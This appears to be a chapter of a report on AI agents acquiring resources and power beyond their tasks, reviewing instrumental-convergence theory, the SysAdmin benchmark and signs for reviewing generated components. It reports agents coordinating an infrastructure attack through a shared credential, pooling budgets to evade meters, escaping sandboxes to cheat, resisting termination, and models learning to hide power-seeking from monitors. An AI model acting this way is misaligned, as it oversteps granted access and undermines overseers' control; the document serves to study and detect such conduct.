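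Running time is harder to classify. The agent that started the main message board was working on a task it considered impossible. When a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, the first handed over its notes and let the second continue. Neither agent's budget grew and the total stayed the same, so Ye and Tan's conservation rule would have held. However, one line of work could now draw on two budgets, which a meter that checks only totals would not flag.

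### What a review before the run could have found

Only the AI Scientist's acquisition was plainly visible in code that someone could have read before running it. Comparing two versions would show a changed time limit as a single line, and a program that starts copies of itself is easy to flag. But the system wrote its code as it went along, so the researchers would have had to review each new version.

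ROME and the OpenAI agents decided what to acquire while they were running. Capability inference on their tools would have shown that they could run commands and, at least indirectly, send data over a network. Almost every coding agent can do both, so the result wouldn't have distinguished these agents from others.

A review of OpenAI's configuration could have found part of the problem. Before July, many agents shared one credential for the package server, and they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer who checked the agents' authority as well as their permissions might have noticed this channel. The reviewer could also have seen that the server could reach the internet, so the agents' isolation depended on the server having no exploitable flaws.

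Removing the shared credential after the July outage did not stop the agents from leaving messages, because they found another way to do it. An agent's eventual authority can also depend on mistakes made by people who don't know it exists. For example, strangers had left access tokens in a public dataset, and a review of OpenAI's files would not have revealed them.

Checking actions during the run would probably have helped more. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they happen, but the company did not use it in this evaluation. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

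### Why these cases don't give a rate

In the July figures, the estimated share of agents that attacked depends heavily on which agents one counts. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. If the first few agents had not found a way to communicate, there might have been no attack.

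The setting was also unusual, because the agents had reduced safeguards, very large budgets and many tasks with no known solution. OpenAI reports that its production set-up can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this benchmark more than a hundredfold. This suggests a much lower rate in ordinary use, but the experiments are preliminary and the result may not apply to other companies' agents.

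Published cases are a biased sample. An attack on another company is much more likely to come to light than an agent holding a key it doesn't need. Companies decide which of their own incidents to disclose, and better monitoring could increase the number of reports even if agents' behavior stayed the same.

More cases certainly exist. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. These incidents may not all involve an acquisition. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. To calculate a rate from such a log, companies would also have to count the runs in which an agent could have acquired something but did not.

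## When is acquisition a sign of power-seeking?

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task requires. An unauthorised acquisition, such as the build-log component's new API key, can be power-seeking, but it may also have been required by the task or caused by a mistake in the code. Some theorists expect capable AI systems to seek power whatever their goals, so a reviewer has to know whether the arguments for this apply to a generated component.

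### Why power helps with many goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals seemed harmless. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. A subgoal is convergent if reaching it would make success more likely for many different final goals in many different situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. Money, computing power and credentials are similarly useful for many purposes.

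Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept the weaker version of the thesis, that extra resources could become useful to a system depending on its objective and constraints, but reject the stronger version, that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

### A theorem about optimal agents

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy determines which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state s is then

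Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many reward functions

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

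Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For example, such an agent could end up permanently in one of three states, called "off", "room A" and "room B". The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent can settle permanently in states other than shutdown, rearranging the rewards favours avoiding shutdown at least as often as it favours shutdown.

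The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's policy is optimal, which learned policies rarely are in complicated environments.
- The agent can observe which state it is in, and the number of states is finite.
- The larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, although designers try to choose good rewards.

Turner and colleagues discuss these limits and expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. They also claim that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture and doesn't follow from the theorem. They describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

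### Extra options and what they are worth

A simpler result needs fewer assumptions. If an agent can choose from a set of options O, and it receives extra options at no cost so that it can now choose from a larger set O′, then

max over O′ ≥ max over O

If an agent gains abilities without losing any, the best value it can attain can't fall, because it can still do everything it could do before. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power means ability gained without any loss, the claim that power is useful is true almost by definition and therefore uninteresting.

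Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that the idea has more substance than this. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, he chooses them by a random process that favours no outcome in advance, excludes no set of goals, and never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. An agent's power depends on the range of probabilities it can give to the outcomes. Tarsney compares four ways in which situation X might give an agent more power than situation Y.

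| What X offers compared with Y | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Everything Y offers, and more | Chooses X more often than Y |
| Room to improve on everything Y offers, whatever the goal | Almost certainly chooses X |
| A relabelled copy of everything Y offers, and more | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| Room to improve on a relabelled copy of everything Y offers | Chooses X more often than Y |

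The second row goes beyond Gallow's near-tautology because an agent in that position would give something up or take some risk to reach X. An agent might do this for more money or computing power, although Tarsney admits that a resource that helps with every possible goal is an idealisation.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases, no ranking of options by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

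| Agent's goals | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the option that protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses the option that gives it a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the options by power would predict both choices.

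Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. When power is limited and seeking it is risky, the thesis may be little help in predicting what agents will do. Generated components are mostly in this situation. For example, a second API key allows more model calls, but it can leak, run up a bill or attract attention.

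Tarsney adds that an agent might dislike seeking power, and that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that another suggested, each of them has complete power over the topping. He also does not argue that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

### Useful things that agents don't pursue

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes between what would help an agent reach its goals and what the agent will actually pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI power-seeking would lead to catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no convincing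 argument that they would.

A reviewer's question is more modest, because an agent that creates an unneeded key does not threaten anyone's future. Thorstad accepts that people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and his paper does not rule out AI systems doing the same on a small scale.

His criticism of the theorem matters more here. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then solve shutdown avoidance by telling agents about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

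Thorstad makes the same point about people. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of ways to rearrange this person's values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. The way an agent acquired its values matters more than how many other values were possible.

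Thorstad's argument that language models understand what people want is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The agents that knowingly joined the July attack showed that a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave during a long task.

### Why the theorems don't apply to fixed code

The agents in all these arguments compare options and choose the one that best serves their goals. The build-log component's `createKey` function makes no comparison. It runs when authentication fails, and it would run the same way if the new key were useless. Describing the function as an optimal policy would explain nothing, because every policy is optimal for an agent that values all outcomes equally.

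The arguments may still apply to the systems that write or run the code. The coding agent chose to include the function, and the component's sub-agents use a model to choose their actions while they run. Tarsney notes that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own but can behave more like agents as part of a larger system.

A search for good designs that scores only task performance, as Hu and colleagues' search did, can also favour acquisition even if no model is seeking power. Training can have a similar effect when it rewards an acquisition, as it did for one of OpenAI's agents.

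### Need, mistake or power-seeking

An acquisition in a generated component has three possible explanations:

- **The task needed it.** A component that replaces expired keys has to create new ones.
- **The generator made a mistake or copied a habit.** A coding agent may have learned to handle errors from programs that had much wider rights.
- **The generator or the running agent sought more than the task required.** It might, for example, obtain spare credentials in case they are useful later.

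The remedy depends on why the component acquired the resource. If the task needs the resource, the team can extend the grant. If the acquisition was a mistake, the team should fix it and search other components for the same pattern. If the generator sought power, the team has reason to review everything else the generator wrote, including parts that looked harmless.

Six signs can help tell these explanations apart. No study has tested them as a set, so they can guide an investigation but are not a scoring system.

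| Sign | What a reviewer can check | What could suggest power-seeking | Is one component enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether the task succeeds without the resource | The task succeeds without it | Yes |
| Proportion | How much the component acquires compared with what it uses | It acquires far more than it uses | Yes |
| Persistence | What remains after the task ends | The component keeps access it no longer needs | Yes |
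| Disclosure | Whether the code, description and logs mention the acquisition | Something removes or disguises the evidence | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Recurrence | Whether the generator does this in unrelated tasks | Different kinds of acquisition appear in different tasks | No |
| Response to refusal | What happens when the team denies access | The agent looks for another route to the same resource | Partly |

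It is best to check first whether the task required the acquisition, because a necessary acquisition needs no further explanation. A reviewer can remove the relevant right in a test environment and run the task, including the unusual cases the component is supposed to handle. If the task still succeeds, the acquisition was unnecessary, but the test doesn't show whether it was a mistake or power-seeking.

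Access that is broader than the task needs, or that outlasts it, often results from carelessness, such as using a convenient wildcard or forgetting to delete a key. Failure to declare an acquisition is weak evidence of power-seeking for the same reason, since many skills' declarations omit some of what they can do. Deleting a log entry about a new key would be much harder to explain as an oversight.

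Open disclosure doesn't rule out power-seeking either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising visible power-seeking could teach a model to seek power discreetly or where monitoring is weak. Disclosure is therefore less reassuring if developers have trained the model to avoid visible signs of power-seeking.

Checking whether acquisition recurs requires many components from the same generator, preferably written for unrelated tasks. Recurrence can distinguish a tendency from a one-off mistake, but a copied habit will also recur. A habit should usually take a similar form each time, such as the same few lines whenever authentication fails. A single copied pattern is a less likely explanation if the generator creates keys in one task, rents machines in another and widens its own role in a third.

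One test can show how fixed code responds when it is refused a resource, but a running agent may respond differently each time, so the test needs repeating. A reviewer can also tell a coding agent to remove the code that acquires the resource, then check whether the next version contains an equivalent. If an agent tries another route after a refusal, that may only show that it is determined to finish its task. One way to check is to give it a task it can complete without the resource and see whether it still tries to acquire it.

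A single sign rarely changes the conclusion by much. Suppose that power-seeking explains 2% of unneeded acquisitions, and that a sign is three times as likely with power-seeking as with a mistake. Finding the sign raises the probability of power-seeking from 2% to about 6%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 36%. Real signs are probably not independent, since an error-prone generator is likely to leave keys behind and fail to mention them.

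### What SysAdmin measured

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how often models seek power when nobody tells them to. Each model worked as a system administrator on an isolated Linux machine and received ten tasks in a row in one conversation, with up to 25 turns for each task. At every turn, it had to give a command and the reasoning behind it.

The baseline was the minimum resources and permissions the task needed. A judge was supposed to flag only what went beyond this minimum, so acquiring more rights was acceptable if the task required them. For example, if the task was to create a user with read-only access to log files, creating the user would be fine, but a model that also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights would exceed the minimum.

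The instructions came in four versions. One included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, one included a warning that people would review its work for shortcuts, one included both, and one included neither. Seven models each did ten runs of every version, for 2,800 tasks in total.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 tasks (1.82%). Threatening termination did not raise the rate, since the version with only the threat produced 1.00% and the other three produced 2.00% to 2.14%. People confirmed 40 of the 51 flags. Azarm and colleagues then corrected each model's rate for the judge's errors with the formula

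corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of tasks flagged, q₀ the share of harmless tasks that the judge cleared, and q₁ the share of power-seeking tasks that it flagged. They estimated q₀ at 0.996 and q₁ at 1. For all the models together, this gives 1.43%, which is the same as 40 out of 2,800.

| Model | Tasks flagged | Corrected rate | Resource acquisition score | Score for resisting a change of goal |
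|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.03% | 0.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 5.56% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.8% | 0.28% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 1.54% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1.3% | 0.78% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The uncorrected average for resource acquisition was 0.87%. This seems to be an average severity score, not a share of tasks, because the judge could give scores such as 0.5 or 0.8. The average for modifying the environment was 2.38%, which is higher than the share of tasks flagged for any kind of power-seeking.

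A model's overall rate of power-seeking poorly predicts its score for acquiring resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate but one of the lower acquisition scores, while GPT-5 mini had the highest acquisition score and one of the lowest overall rates.

### False alarms and missing cases

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 24 of the 51 flags, and many of these may have been mistakes. The model could see the names of all ten tasks and sometimes started the next one without being asked. In one run, it finished summarising a log, then invented a data-processing task and installed two programs for it. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that some of this behavior was hallucination, and that separating it out would have lowered the Gemini scores. The correction doesn't separate it out, because it applies one false alarm rate to all seven models.

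Some flags for self-preservation are also debatable. When Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the 70% threshold, it sometimes went back to repair earlier tasks it had failed, and it openly gave the threshold as its reason. This went beyond the current task, but it was improving work the user had asked for.

The rates are also low partly because the researchers excluded some behavior. Their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but they separately counted refusals to obey an order to abandon the work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these orders, mostly because they arrived as user messages and looked like an attempt to trick it. Its suspicion was reasonable in one respect, since the researchers could not send it a system message mid-conversation. They had also adjusted the judge to ignore unneeded administrator commands if using them was standard practice, though a reviewer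 of generated components may want to find such habits.

People checked all 51 flagged tasks but only a sample of the other 2,749. They found no missed cases in the first 51 unflagged tasks they checked, or in the additional ones they checked later. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the rest either. A clean sample of 51 can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 6%, or more than 150 cases. The additional checks lower this figure, but Azarm and colleagues don't report how many there were. In a separate test, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which a model was instructed to acquire privileges and resist termination, so it can detect blatant power-seeking, but subtle cases may be harder.

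The flag rate rose from 1.0% for tasks that took up to five turns to 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20. After allowing for differences between tasks, each additional turn raised the odds of a flag by about 22%. Within individual models, the link was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of it. A struggling model also has more opportunities to do something unnecessary. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, which may be why it had no flags.

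Components that run for hours could therefore have higher rates than these short tasks suggest. All seven models also have newer successors, including the GPT-5.6 Sol model that took part in the July attack. The results are a baseline for how often older models sought power in ordinary administration work, but they don't give a current rate.

### Ability and inclination

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests whether models can do what an AI system would need to do to copy itself, such as obtaining cloud machines and keeping a copy running. Success shows that a model can acquire these resources when asked, but not whether it would try to without being asked. SysAdmin tests this inclination by giving models ordinary tasks and checking for unrequested acquisitions.

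A reviewer needs evidence of both ability and inclination. A model that can't open a cloud account won't produce a component that successfully opens one, however inclined it is, and a very able model may never acquire anything unnecessary. Low rates in SysAdmin can also reflect a lack of ability or persistence, as Grok 4 Fast shows, so a more able successor could have a higher rate even if its developer had done nothing to encourage power-seeking.

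### Who decides what a task needs?

Both the definition of power-seeking and the SysAdmin baseline depend on what a task needs, and people can disagree about this. Azarm and colleagues found that their judges faced the same uncertainty as the models they were judging. The judges were too strict at first, so the researchers had to revise the judges' instructions. The rate they measured therefore depends on how they revised them.

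A written grant removes much of the disagreement by stating in advance what a component may acquire. If the build-log team has listed one API key and the component creates another, nobody has to guess what the team would have wanted. But what a grant allows isn't always what the task needs.

| | The task needs it | The task doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the grant** | An ordinary authorised acquisition | The grant is too broad |
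| **Outside the grant** | The grant is too narrow, and the component should stop or ask | A mistake or power-seeking |

SysAdmin shows why granting broad permissions doesn't solve the problem. The models had administrator rights on their machines, so checking their actions against their permissions would have found very little. The researchers had to compare the actions with what each task needed.

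Writing a grant also takes judgement, but the team exercises it before seeing the component and then applies the same standard to every version. The team can still change the grant if a task turns out to need more, as long as a person makes the change and records the reason.

### The key-creation function

The build-log component's key-creation function is outside the grant, so the team can reject the function without knowing why the coding agent wrote it. The team can use the six signs to decide what else to do.

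The component doesn't need a second key on an ordinary night. When authentication fails, a new key might let it finish that night's summaries, but it could also stop and report the failure. The function is useful for one kind of error but isn't necessary for the task.

To judge whether the acquisition is proportionate, the reviewer should check how many keys the function can create and what each one permits. One key limited to summaries would be a modest excess. If the function runs again after every failure, an outage at the provider could leave dozens of keys. A key with administrator rights would go far beyond what the summaries need. The key also persists because nothing in the component deletes it, but forgetting to clean up is a common mistake.

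The function has a plain name and sits in the error-handling code, which makes concealment unlikely. The reviewer should still check whether the function appears in the component's description and whether the component logs each new key.

The test with an expired key can also show how the component responds to refusal, if the test account is not allowed to create another key. If the component stops with an error, the function is probably a simple attempt to recover. If it searches the machine for other credentials, the team should investigate further, starting with whether the search was written into fixed code or chosen by one of the sub-agents.

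None of this shows whether the coding agent tends to acquire more than it needs. To find out, the team could ask it to write twenty unrelated components, some of which use services that reject their credentials. If the components create keys only after authentication errors, and in much the same way each time, that would suggest a copied habit. The team could then add a rule against it to the agent's instructions and search its earlier components for the same pattern. If the agent also adds spare credentials where nothing has failed, the team should review the rest of its work before using the agent again for components that handle credentials.
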